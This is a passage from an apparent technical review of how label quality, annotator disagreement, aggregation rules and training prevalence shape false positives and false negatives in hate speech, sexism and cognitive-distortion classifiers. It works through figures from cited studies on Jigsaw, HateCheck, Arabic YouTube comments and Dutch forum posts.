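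Measuring both rates requires rechecking both the positive and the negative labels. Lopez Long, O'Neil and Kübler (2021), in *On the Interaction between Annotation Quality and Classifier Performance*, rechecked only the positives. They took 3,456 comments that crowd workers had labelled abusive in Jigsaw's data and judged 1,581 of them abusive. Most of the others were arguments that attacked an idea rather than a person. One was a positive ramen restaurant review that contained mild profanity. In their random sample, the abusive share fell from 8.1% to 3.8% after rechecking, which implies that b was about 4.5% by their standard. Because a is unknown, we cannot use the formula to determine whether these labels make a classifier over-flag or under-flag overall.

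A simple classifier trained on the crowd workers' labels reproduced some of their errors. Only 56% of the rechecked comments it flagged in the random sample were abusive by the experts' standard. It also found only 23% of the comments that the crowd workers had called abusive. Judging by its precision and recall, it flagged about 2.8% of all comments, a smaller share than even the experts considered abusive. When a class is rare and the model is weak, few texts reach the threshold, so a classifier trained on labels that mark too many texts as abusive does not necessarily over-flag.

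### How the merging rule changes the labels

When several people label each text, the rule for merging their answers affects the final label's recall and false alarm rate. Suppose three annotators work independently, each with a recall of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 0.1. If one positive vote is enough, a harmful text is missed only when all three annotators miss it, so recall is 1 − 0.3³, or 0.97. If all three must agree, recall is 0.7³, or 0.34. If a majority is enough, recall is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³, or 0.78. Replacing 0.7 with 0.1 and 0.3 with 0.9 in these calculations gives the false alarm rates.

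| Rule | Recall of the labels | False alarm rate of the labels | Positive labels per 1,000 texts, 100 of them harmful | True probability at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any vote | 0.97 | 0.27 | 341 | 33% |
| Majority | 0.78 | 0.03 | 104 | 62% |
| Unanimity | 0.34 | 0.001 | 35 | No text reaches the threshold |

The last column shows the results of the formula for label error. With the same annotators and texts, a classifier over-flags under the first rule and under-flags under the second. Under the third rule, even a plainly harmful text scores only 0.34, so the classifier flags nothing at a threshold of 0.5.

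These figures assume independent errors, but annotators often make mistakes on the same texts. Suppose half the harmful texts are overt, so that each annotator finds 95% of them, and half are subtle, so that each finds 45%. Average recall is still 0.7, but a majority vote now raises it only to 0.71. The majority finds 43% of the subtle texts, slightly fewer than one annotator would. If all three annotators always gave the same answer, every rule for combining their votes would produce the same labels as a single annotator.

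Language models used as annotators also share errors. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, had four models classify 3,728 sentences from HateCheck, a collection of test sentences for hate speech classifiers. All four were wrong on the same 26 sentences, so a vote among them would not have corrected these errors. Independent errors would have produced 9.5 times fewer such sentences. Twenty-four of the 26 were attacks such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck does not count as hate because they target no protected group.

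The rule for combining annotators' labels also affects classifiers trained on real data. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) compared majority labels with minority labels, which follow the annotators who were outvoted. On one dataset, models trained on minority labels identified more posts as sexist, and in general the models amplified differences between the sets of labels. The threshold is a likely reason for the amplification. Suppose annotators mark 60 of 100 similar posts as positive and the classifier gives each post a score of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags all 100. If annotators mark only 40 and the classifier gives each post 0.4, it flags none.

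The best rule for combining annotators' labels depends on the dataset's purpose. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends majority voting when a dataset should enforce one definition, since the annotators are meant to hold similar views. It recommends against letting the majority override the minority's labels when the annotators are diverse, because those labels carry opposing views. A group that is often the target of hate may also be a minority among annotators, in which case majority voting discards the judgements of the people most likely to recognize that hate.

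### Guidelines as thresholds

Telling annotators to mark a text "only if clear" has the same effect as setting a high threshold. They wrongly mark fewer harmless texts but miss more harmful ones. Suppose 70 of 100 similar posts are harmful, but cautious annotators mark only 30. The classifier learns to give these posts a score of 0.3 and, at a threshold of 0.5, misses all 70 harmful ones. Telling annotators to mark a text "if in doubt" has the opposite effect.

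The wording of a question can change how often people label a text offensive. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers about tweets in African American English, a dialect common among, but not limited to, African Americans. When asked whether a tweet was offensive to them, workers answered "yes" 26.9% of the time and "maybe" 12.5%. When asked whether it could be offensive to anyone, they answered "yes" 42.5% of the time and "maybe" 25.1%. A team that counted "maybe" as positive would get 39.4% positive labels from the first question and 67.6% from the second. The choice of question and the treatment of "maybe" could therefore together more than double the size of the positive class for the same tweets.

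Annotators also set their own thresholds when guidelines leave room for it. HateXplain is a dataset of posts that annotators labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. According to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), 42.6% of their disagreement was about whether a post was hateful or offensive. This fits the idea that people differ in how bad a post must be before they call it hate.

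The wording of a definition can also shift the threshold for a single group. Wang and Song repeated part of their test with HateCheck's own definition in the prompt. It lists national and ethnic origin among the protected characteristics but does not mention immigration status. One model, Hy4 Preview, then missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had caught before, on the grounds that immigrants were not on the list. But listing a characteristic did not reliably help. Some models missed more hate against women than against other groups, and still did when given the definition, which lists sex.

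### Training samples with too much harm

Raising the share of harmful texts in the training data, as OpenAI did with active learning, makes the classifier's scores too high in ordinary use, even if every label is correct.

The correction uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a text is positive equal the prevalence odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common such a text is among positives than among negatives. Enrichment changes the prevalence odds but leaves the likelihood ratio alone, as long as the mix of texts within each class stays the same. To correct a score, one therefore removes the training prevalence and puts in the real one:

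true odds = odds from the score × (prevalence odds in use / prevalence odds in training).

A classifier trained on a sample that is half hateful will over-flag heavily at a threshold of 0.5 on a platform where 0.29% of texts are hateful. The odds that a text was hateful were 1 in the training sample, but they are 0.0029 / 0.9971, or about 0.0029, on the platform. A score of 0.9, which is odds of 9, therefore means true odds of 9 × 0.0029, or 0.026, which is a probability of about 2.6%. A text on the platform is more likely hateful than not only if its score is above 0.997.

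A classifier can also under-flag when harmful posts are more common in use than in its training data. Suppose a service trains a classifier on random posts, 1% of them harmful, and then uses it on posts that users have reported, 30% of them harmful. A score of 0.1 now corresponds to about an 82% probability that the post is harmful, so the usual threshold of 0.5 is far too high.

The correction fails when builders find texts by searching for keywords, because this also changes the mix of texts within each class. One of the datasets that Sap and colleagues studied began with a search for 1,000 terms from an online database of hate speech. Of its 24,783 tweets, 83% were labeled "offensive" or "hate speech". Many of the harmless tweets in such a sample also contain the search terms, so the training data includes few ordinary harmless tweets.

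### Words and dialects that stand in for harm

A classifier can also learn to treat a harmless feature as a sign of harm because the two often occur together in the training data. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that Jigsaw's early models, trained on discussions between Wikipedia editors, gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so a comment with that word was six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. About 9.6% of comments in the test set were toxic, which suggests that roughly 58% of comments containing "gay" were toxic. At that rate, a classifier that scored comments only on whether they contained the word would flag all those that did at a threshold of 0.5.

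Google says that the team behind Perspective API audited its training labels and found them correct, and that most comments naming a race, religion or gender were toxic. The model did not learn that the words themselves were neutral because the data had too few harmless comments that used them.

Dixon and colleagues therefore added 4,620 passages to the training data, taken from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly. The variation in false positive rates between identity terms fell by 29%, so most of it remained. The variation rose by 5% in a control model trained with the same number of random passages. The area under the ROC curve on ordinary comments fell only from 0.960 to 0.959.

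Human labels were partly responsible for differences in error rates between dialects. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on the keyword-based dataset and tested it on tweets in African American English and in white-aligned English, meaning English associated with white speakers. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. It also missed 7.9% of harmful tweets in white-aligned English, compared with 1.1% in African American English.

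The same paper shows that part of the bias came from annotators who did not take dialect into account. When the researchers told crowd workers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the share who said it could offend anyone fell from 42.5% to 33.1%. When they asked workers to consider the author's likely race, the share was 30.1%. This experiment is stronger evidence than the error rates, which rely on the labels in question. But it doesn't establish which answers were right, and three quarters of the workers were white.

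Some models still show these patterns. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested an older open model trained on Jigsaw data, which gave an average toxicity score of 0.28 to 10,000 tweets in African American English and 0.15 to 10,000 in standard American English. Nobody had checked whether the tweets were harmless, so the gap is not a difference in false positive rates. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), two of three small language models flagged a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents.

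Filters that remove text from a language model's training data can have a similar effect. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that one such filter, Shutterstock, flagged 47.3% of mentions of men, 61.4% of mentions of women and 66.9% of mentions of non-binary people. Some of these texts may have been harmful, so the figures again show differences in how often text was flagged, not in how often it was flagged wrongly.

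Offensive words explain only some of the false positives. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, tested eleven language models on comments that human annotators considered harmless. All eleven wrongly flagged a larger share of comments with offensive words than of comments without them. Yet about half of GPT-4o's false positives contained no such words, partly because there were far more comments without them. Putting a topic in front of a comment changed the false positive rate, so models also react to what a comment seems to be about.

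Tests on newer models suggest that identity words alone now cause fewer false flags. In Wang and Song's study, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of the 13 errors on sentences about Black people involved slurs that members of the group use among themselves, which the HateCheck test set includes for only some groups. When Wang and Song compared sentences that differed only in the group named, the excess in false flags for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points.

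The remaining bias was mostly towards misses. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. The models often described these sentences as personal dislike, but called the same words hate speech when they were about transgender people. Test sentences can isolate this effect, but they cannot show whether it came from training labels or something else in training.

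### Why classifiers miss harm without telltale words

Hateful texts without slurs or insults are hard to learn from labels because keyword searches rarely bring them into the training data, annotators are more likely to overlook them, and each of their words is common in harmless texts. When Lopez Long and colleagues looked closely at comments that crowd workers had called abusive, they found 1,172 with explicit abuse and only 402 with implicit abuse. A classifier trained on such data gives implicitly abusive texts scores close to those of ordinary texts, so it under-flags them.

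Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, compared five systems on implicit hate and on harmless texts that resemble hate, such as posts that quote a hateful remark to criticize it. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are language models trained to detect unsafe content. The results for English were as follows:

| System | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Implicit hate missed | Area under the ROC curve |
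|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

The keyword list gives no scores, so its last figure is the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of text, where 0.5 also means guessing. The toxicity classifier could not tell implicit hate from harmless text that looks like it, and no choice of threshold would change that. PolyGuard missed far less than the large Qwen3Guard but flagged more than twice as many harmless texts. The two models ranked the texts almost equally well, so much of this difference comes from their different thresholds.

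In Hindi written in Latin letters, the large Qwen3Guard missed 77.1% of implicit hate and PolyGuard missed 40.0%. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety software, and they tested the last three models on a task their developers didn't build them for. The results still suggest that larger models can learn more than a list of bad words, at least in languages where they have good training data.

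Some harm cannot be recognized from the text alone. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a message that asks a 13-year-old not to tell their mother about "our chats". The sender could be a stranger grooming the child or an older sibling planning a surprise. An annotator who sees only the message has to guess, and a classifier trained on such labels learns to reproduce those guesses.

### Labels made by a language model

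Because human annotators disagree, some researchers use language models to label texts instead. Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to label 2,530 texts in which people described personal problems. Two human annotators had earlier agreed on only 33.7% of the texts they had both labelled. The researchers ran each model five times per text with each of two prompts and two settings for randomness, and kept labels that appeared in at least four of the five runs.

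Agreement between runs of GPT-4 was 0.78 at the less random setting, measured with Fleiss's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. Classifiers trained on GPT-4's labels also had higher F1 scores than those trained on the human labels. For whether a text contained any distortion, the scores were 0.84 and 0.77 respectively.

Neither result shows that the labels are correct. A program that marked every text of more than 100 words as distorted would agree with itself perfectly, and a classifier could easily learn its rule. The F1 scores have this weakness because the researchers tested each classifier against the same kind of labels it had learned from. Five runs of one model are also much less independent than five people, so keeping the most frequent label removes random variation but leaves any systematic error in place.

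In one of the paper's examples, a mother wrote that her five-year-old daughter was hearing voices. With one of the prompts, GPT-4 found the distortion called personalization, or taking undue responsibility for outside events, in all ten runs, while GPT-4o found no distortion in any of its ten. Each model was consistent about whether the text contained a distortion, but at least one of them was wrong.

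The models also differed in which distortions they assigned often. With the same prompt and the less random setting, GPT-4 assigned emotional reasoning (treating feelings as facts) to 37.9% of texts, while GPT-4o assigned it to 11.7%.

To check whether the labels were correct, Sharma and colleagues chose 101 texts on which GPT-4's labels and the human labels had nothing in common, and asked three psychology experts which they preferred without saying where the labels came from. The experts' preferences were split almost evenly, and one expert rejected both sets of labels in 45% of cases. Agreement among the experts was only 0.20 by Fleiss's kappa. The researchers conclude that the check was inconclusive, and note that many of the texts describe events without saying what the writer thought about them.

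The switch to GPT-4's labels may nevertheless change whether a classifier tends to over-flag or under-flag. The paper's figures for random guessing imply that GPT-4 found a distortion in about 71% of the test texts, compared with 64% for the human annotators. A classifier trained on GPT-4's labels would therefore tend to flag more texts. The experts could not settle whether those extra flags are false positives or distortions that the human annotators missed.

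## Errors broken down by annotator agreement

If a dataset keeps each annotator's label, researchers can compare a classifier's errors at different levels of agreement. This shows whether the classifier goes wrong on texts that annotators disagree about or on texts they agree on, which a single F1 score doesn't show.

### How the breakdown works

The first step is to group the texts by how many annotators labeled them positive. Three annotators produce four groups, from no positive votes to three. Texts with no positive votes or only one have a negative majority label, so the share that the classifier flags in each of these groups is its false positive rate. Texts with two or three positive votes have a positive majority label, so the share that it fails to flag in each group is its false negative rate.

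The second step is to compare each group's share of the errors with its share of the texts:

share of errors in a group = share of texts in the group × error rate in the group / overall error rate.

The share of a classifier's errors that fall on unanimously labeled texts means little unless we also know what share of all texts are unanimous. Suppose a classifier makes 80% of its errors on unanimous texts. If 80% of all texts are unanimous, its error rate is the same on unanimous and contested texts. If only half are unanimous, its error rate is four times as high on unanimous texts as on contested ones.

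It also matters how many people labelled each text. If a share p of all possible annotators would flag a text, then k annotators chosen at random agree unanimously with probability

pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ.

If people are evenly split on a text, two annotators will agree on it half the time, three will all agree a quarter of the time, and five will all agree about 6% of the time. With few annotators, the unanimous group therefore includes many texts that a larger panel would disagree on, which makes the difference between the unanimous and split groups look smaller than it is.

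### Distorted thinking in Dutch forum posts

Kuber and colleagues broke down classifier errors by annotator agreement for the 100 De Kindertelefoon posts that two annotators had both labelled for cognitive distortions. They compared three classifiers based on the multilingual language model XLM-RoBERTa and trained on the same English and Dutch texts. DCCL hides the differences between the English and Dutch texts, Empath adds information about kinds of words, and Adapters trains small modules inside the model's layers instead of updating the whole model.

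Their counts produce this table:

| | DCCL | Adapters | Empath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted posts flagged | 20 | 19 | 36 |
| Distorted posts missed | 26 | 27 | 10 |
| Other posts wrongly flagged | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Other posts left alone | 46 | 44 | 34 |
| Recall | 43% | 41% | 78% |
| Precision | 91% | 83% | 72% |
| False positive rate | 4% | 8% | 29% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 67% | 74% |

Each column adds up to 94 of the 100 posts, probably because the annotators still disagreed about the other six after their discussion. If they called about half the posts distorted, chance agreement is 50%, and their final kappa of 0.88 means they agreed on 94% of the posts (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.88).

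Of DCCL's 28 errors, 26 were misses. Kuber and colleagues report this as a false negative rate "among disagreements" of 92%. DCCL missed 57% of the distorted posts (26 of 46), and the 92% is easily mistaken for this rate. The two figures can be much further apart. A classifier that finds 99 of 100 distorted posts and makes no false positives has a miss rate of 1%, but misses make up 100% of its errors.

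The main results of the paper contain a similar trap. The researchers prefer high recall for this task, because nobody can help with a distortion that the classifier misses. DCCL has the highest recall in their results, at 0.73, compared with 0.69 for Empath and 0.67 for Adapters. But these figures are weighted recall, which averages the recall of the two classes in proportion to their size. If a classifier gets c₁ of n₁ distorted posts right and c₀ of n₀ other posts, out of N in total, its weighted recall is

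(n₁ / N) × (c₁ / n₁) + (n₀ / N) × (c₀ / n₀) = (c₁ + c₀) / N.

The figure called "recall" is actually accuracy. A forum that wanted to find as many distorted posts as possible might choose DCCL because of this figure, even though Empath found almost twice as many in the doubly labelled sample.

The significance tests ignore the direction of errors too. They count only whether each answer was right, so they found a significant difference between DCCL and Adapters, which tend to err in the same direction, but none between DCCL and Empath. Of the 94 posts, DCCL flagged 22 and Empath flagged 50. If both were equally likely to flag a post, a gap that large would occur in about one sample in a thousand.

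The labels alone cannot explain this gap. The guidelines required annotators to answer "No" if a post was open to interpretation, which should make a classifier trained on their labels less likely to flag posts. The English training texts might have the opposite effect, since 63% of them were labeled "distorted", compared with 39% of the Dutch posts. But all three classifiers were trained on both sets, so the training method must also affect whether a classifier makes more false positives or more false negatives, or at least where its scores fall relative to the threshold.

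### Do the classifiers have a blind spot for clear cases?

For each classifier, 74% to 79% of the errors were on posts that the annotators had agreed on before any discussion. Kuber and colleagues suggest that the models may have a "blind spot" for straightforward cases, but say this needs further analysis. Judging this suggestion requires knowing how many of the posts were straightforward.

The first kappa allows an estimate. With labels split about evenly, a kappa of 0.52 means that the annotators initially agreed on 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.52, or 76% of the posts. If all 76 are among the 94 in the table, they make up 81% of it. The other 18 are posts on which the annotators first disagreed and then reached a common answer. The error rates below depend on this estimate:

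| | Errors on about 76 agreed posts | Errors on about 18 contested posts |
|---|---|---|
| DCCL | 22 (29%) | 6 (33%) |
| Adapters | 23 (30%) | 8 (44%) |
| Empath | 19 (25%) | 5 (28%) |

By this estimate, all three classifiers did slightly worse on the contested posts than on the agreed ones, but with only 18 contested posts, a single error changes the rate by almost 6 percentage points. The estimate of 76 agreed posts is fairly stable. It would be 75 if one annotator had called 40% of posts distorted and the other 60%.

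DCCL and Adapters each missed at least half of the posts that both annotators had independently called distorted, so caution about doubtful cases doesn't fully explain their misses. DCCL made 6 errors on contested posts, so at least 20 of its 26 misses were on posts that both annotators had called distorted. If all 6 of those errors were misses, the annotators had agreed on at most 40 of the 46 distorted posts, and DCCL missed 20 of those. If fewer were misses, the rate would be higher. The same calculation gives the same result for Adapters.

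### Sexism in Arabic comments

In a much larger study, *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) report how common contested texts were and how many errors fell on them. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, from videos on subjects such as marriage, work and women's dress. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not. The annotators were unanimous on 65.9% of the comments and split two to one on the rest. Their agreement (Fleiss's kappa of 0.53) was about the same as the Dutch annotators' before discussion.

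The researchers tested two main kinds of model on a fifth of the comments. They trained MARBERT and AraBERT, two small language models known as encoders, on the majority labels. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, the annotators' definition of sexism and, in most tests, a few labelled examples. Both kinds misclassified 30% to 45% of contested comments and 9% to 23% of unanimous ones. The gap was statistically significant for all three models in every dialect.

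An error rate of 30% to 45% on contested comments is less alarming than it sounds. When the vote is two to one, an annotator picked at random disagrees with the majority label a third of the time, so the models did about as well as a single annotator would, or somewhat worse. The next table makes the same comparison at every level of agreement:

| Annotators who called the comment sexist | Share of all comments | Flagged by a random annotator | Flagged by the encoders | Flagged by GPT-5.6 Terra |
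|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 41.6% | 0% | 12–14% | 18–23% |
| 1 of 3 | 16.1% | 33% | about 30% | 51–59% |
| 2 of 3 | 18.1% | 67% | 44–69% | about 80% |
| 3 of 3 | 24.3% | 100% | 78–80% | 93% |

Figures marked "about" are estimates based on the models' total flags and errors, and the ranges in the two middle rows cover results for each dialect and for all three combined. On contested comments, the encoders flagged roughly as many as a randomly chosen annotator would. They did worse on unanimous comments, missing about a fifth of those that all three annotators had called sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra missed few of those, but it flagged more than half of the comments that only one annotator had objected to and around a fifth of those that no annotator had objected to.

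These differences barely affect the overall score. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.77 for AraBERT, the better of the two encoders. Yet false positives made up 71% to 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors, compared with 42% to 58% of the encoders'. With all dialects together, GPT-5.6 Terra made an average of 206 false positives and 64 false negatives, or rates of 27% and 11%.

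Bazaid and Zubiaga conclude that the two kinds of model err in opposite directions. That is clearly true of GPT-5.6 Terra, but less so of the encoders, whose errors split about evenly between false positives and false negatives. The encoders still have a higher false negative rate than false positive rate, because there were fewer sexist comments than other comments.

GPT-5.6 Terra produced 206 false positives with the annotators' definition of sexism and 238 when the researchers replaced it with one that covered sexism against anyone. Recall changed by only about one percentage point. A mismatch in definitions can therefore add false positives, but it doesn't explain most of them.

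The researchers also compared contested comments' share of errors with their share of all comments in each class, which the Dutch study did not do. Among comments with a negative majority label, 16% to 31% were contested, depending on the test set, but contested comments accounted for 18% to 61% of false positives. Among comments with a positive majority label, 37% to 41% were contested, and they accounted for 32% to 74% of false negatives. Contested comments were overrepresented among errors in 55 of the 56 comparisons across models and test sets.

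Some models have only a narrow gap in error rate between contested and unanimous texts. Four smaller language models built for Arabic flagged 27% to 52% of the comments that no annotator had called sexist. On Egyptian comments, their error rates were about the same for contested and unanimous texts, or higher for the unanimous ones. A narrow gap can therefore mean that a classifier does badly on easy cases. This fits the Dutch results, where error rates on agreed posts were an estimated 25% to 30%, although having only two annotators would also have narrowed the gap.

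### What the misclassified comments were about

Bazaid and Zubiaga sorted 245 of the errors by content, including 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged and both encoders got right. Of the 89, 35 gave religious advice or told women to dress or behave modestly, such as one saying that the hijab is an obligation. All three annotators had labelled 23 of those 35 as not sexist. Another 22 of the 89 were neutral discussions of gender roles, money or law, and 12 attacked one particular woman.

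The encoders made a different kind of mistake, with both missing 73 sexist comments that GPT-5.6 Terra caught. In 21 of these, the sexism was a generalization inside a longer comment, such as a self-described pharmacist's claim that spinsters and divorced women take most psychiatric drugs. Another 20 assigned women a traditional role, sometimes as praise, and 9 blamed victims. All three annotators had labeled 35 of the 73 sexist, so about half the misses were clear cases. Comments like these often lack the insults that a small model can easily learn to recognize.

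The counts don't establish that GPT-5.6 Terra is especially likely to flag religious advice. The researchers sorted only misclassified comments, so we don't know how many religious comments the model classified correctly. If two fifths of all harmless comments in the test set were religious, 35 out of 89 is about what we would expect even if the model flagged them no more often than other harmless comments. One person also did all the sorting. The examples are better evidence of what kinds of errors occur than of which comments the model is most likely to misclassify.

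The encoders may have done better on religious comments because they were trained on thousands of the annotators' decisions, while GPT-5.6 Terra was given only the definition and at most 24 examples. The definition did not include the borderline cases illustrated in the annotators' guidelines. GPT-5.6 Terra's false positives might therefore reflect a different view of gender norms, a bias against religious content, or a lack of information about where these annotators drew the line.

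### Earlier evidence that majority labels flatter classifiers

Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) linked errors to disagreement in *Agreeing to Disagree*. They had five crowd workers label each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter as offensive or not. The workers were unanimous on about 43% of the tweets, split four to one on 29% and three to two on 28%. A classifier trained on the tweets with more agreement had an F1 score of 0.86 on unanimous tweets, 0.77 on those with one dissenter and 0.57 on those with two.

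This helps to explain why some benchmarks look almost solved. Most systems in OffensEval, a 2020 competition, had F1 scores above 0.90, probably because the test contained few hard cases. When Leonardelli and colleagues had five workers relabel a sample of the test tweets, all five agreed on 76% of them and split three to two on fewer than 10%. The competing systems had an average F1 of 0.92 on the unanimous tweets and 0.66 on those that split the workers three to two.

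Workers also disagreed more often about tweets that most of them considered offensive. They were unanimous on only about a quarter of these, compared with about half of the tweets that most considered harmless. Deleting contested texts from such a dataset therefore removes a larger share of the positive class than of the negative class, which makes recall look better than it is.

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examines how well a classifier could perform if judged against individual annotators' labels instead of the majority's. To separate real differences of opinion from carelessness, it estimates each annotator's primary label, the one that person would give most often if asked about the same text many times.

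The toxicity dataset from Jigsaw contains about 100,000 labels from annotators who saw the same comment more than once. If annotators depart from their primary label with probability f, two answers from the same person differ with probability r = 2f(1 − f), so

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

Among comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes f about 17.6%. A comment with 60% toxic votes has an adjusted toxic share of (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176), or about 65%. The adjustment makes majorities larger because some of the dissent was accidental.

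Gordon and colleagues then tested an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority label. Its score was perfect by the usual method, but measured against the adjusted individual labels, it had a precision of 0.77, a recall of 0.49 and an area under the ROC curve of 0.73. The best published model at the time had an area of 0.95 by the usual method.

Recall suffers most because many of the people who object to a comment are in the minority. Suppose that 70% of people object to each of 10 comments, and 10% object to each of another 90. A classifier that follows the majority flags the first 10. If one person judges each comment, there are on average 7 objections to the flagged comments and 9 to the others. The classifier's precision is then 70%, but its recall is only 44%, because it catches 7 of the 16 objections. Evaluating it against majority labels hides the objections it misses.

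The same thing happened to a real model, a popular classifier. On the adjusted labels, its precision hardly changed, but its recall fell from 0.83 to 0.50. For comparison, always following the majority was right 99.7% of the time on a task where annotators chose between the meanings of a word.

The ceiling of 0.73 depends on how self-contradiction is estimated, and rises to 0.81 with a method that doesn't use repeated labels. It also applies only to classifiers that answer yes or no. A classifier that scored comments by the share of people who object could rank those with 40% objections above those with 5%, which the imaginary majority classifier cannot do, and could therefore achieve a larger area. This second limitation doesn't affect the finding about recall, since a platform eventually has to decide whether to flag each comment.

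### Training on the disagreement itself

Classifiers can be trained on the individual votes to keep information that majority labels discard. With soft labels, a comment that two of three annotators called sexist gets a target of 0.67 instead of 1. Per-annotator training, also called perspectivist training, gives the model a separate output for each annotator, so it learns to predict which annotators would object as well as how many.

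To see what soft labels change, suppose that a share p of annotators would flag a text. A well-trained classifier with soft labels gives it a score of p. A classifier with majority labels learns how often three such annotators would produce a positive majority, which is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If 30% of annotators would flag a text, the classifier trained on soft labels scores it 0.30 and the one trained on hard labels scores it 0.22. If 70% would flag it, the scores are 0.70 and 0.78. Soft labels therefore pull scores towards the middle, but both classifiers flag the same texts at a threshold of 0.5 because their scores cross 0.5 at the same point. The advantage of soft labels is that a service can set its threshold at 0.3 if it wants to flag everything that at least 30% of annotators would object to.

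The results for Arabic comments are close to what this predicts. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared both methods with majority labels for two encoders on four test sets, and Macro-F1 did not change significantly in any of the 16 comparisons. Soft labels brought the encoders' scores closer to the annotators' votes on contested comments in seven of eight cases, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six.

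With MARBERT on all three dialects together, scores moved an average of 13 percentage points closer to the share of votes on contested comments and 5 points further away on unanimous ones. There were more than twice as many unanimous comments as contested ones, so the gain and the loss almost cancelled out. Per-annotator training matched the votes best on average, but by a small margin, and its effects varied by dialect.

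Neither method taught the models which comments people would disagree about. The area under the ROC curve, this time with contested comments as the positive class, was 0.58 to 0.67 for the encoders and 0.59 to 0.60 for a simple model that only weighted the words in each comment. It was 0.54 to 0.62 for GPT-5.6 Terra, which was asked to predict the votes. A service that sends texts with middling scores to a human reviewer should therefore not expect to catch most of the contested ones.

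Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving contested texts out of the training data. In experiments by Leonardelli and colleagues, a classifier trained on 900 tweets with unanimous labels had an F1 score of 0.75, the same as one trained on 2,700 tweets from all levels of agreement. Labels decided by three-to-two votes still contained information about which tweets were offensive. A classifier trained only on those tweets scored 0.64, and the score fell to 0.51 when the researchers replaced the labels with random ones.

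### Personal thresholds

Another response to disagreement is to keep one classifier and let each reader choose a threshold. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, tested this idea with 17,280 people in the United States, who each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment, and they disagreed in some way on 85% of them, partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen many likely to divide people.

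With other factors held constant, LGBTQ+ participants' odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times those of other participants. The odds were lower for participants who regularly saw others receive abuse, perhaps because they had become used to it.

No single setting suited these participants. Even when Perspective API gave a comment a score of at least 0.9, they considered it toxic only about half the time. Instagram's warning to users who are about to post an abusive comment, by contrast, missed most of the very toxic comments in a test. The researchers posted 150 comments that participants had rated very toxic and 50 that they had not, and the warning appeared for 41 of the 150 and none of the 50.

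The researchers then looked for the threshold on Perspective API's score that best predicted, by F1 score, which comments people did not want to see. The best single threshold for everyone had an accuracy of only 37%. With a separate threshold for each person, average accuracy rose to 68%. The median personal threshold was 0.61, but for 21.6% of participants the best threshold was 0, which means flagging everything. Separate thresholds for demographic groups raised accuracy by about a fifth at most, so people within a group still differ greatly.

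The improvement in accuracy from 37% to 68% exaggerates the benefit of personal thresholds. The single threshold was the best one by F1, not by accuracy, and either flagging everything or flagging nothing would have been right at least half the time, which is better than 37%. Each personal threshold also appears to have been chosen and tested on the same 20 or so ratings, so some of the gain is probably luck. The wide spread of personal thresholds is more convincing evidence than the accuracy figures.

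Personal thresholds also suit only some decisions. A reader can hide more or fewer comments without affecting anyone else, but a platform that deletes a post removes it for everyone. Similarly, a forum moderator has to make a single decision about whether to contact a worried teenager.

### Is an error on a contested text really an error?

When two of three annotators call a comment sexist and a classifier doesn't flag it, the classifier's output matches the third annotator's label. Bazaid and Zubiaga argue that much of what counts as error on such comments is genuine disagreement, because the majority label only records which side had two votes. They found 19 misclassified comments that made derogatory generalizations about women but had a majority label of "not sexist". Fourteen of them had one vote for "sexist". Many readers would say that the classifiers were right to flag those 19 comments.

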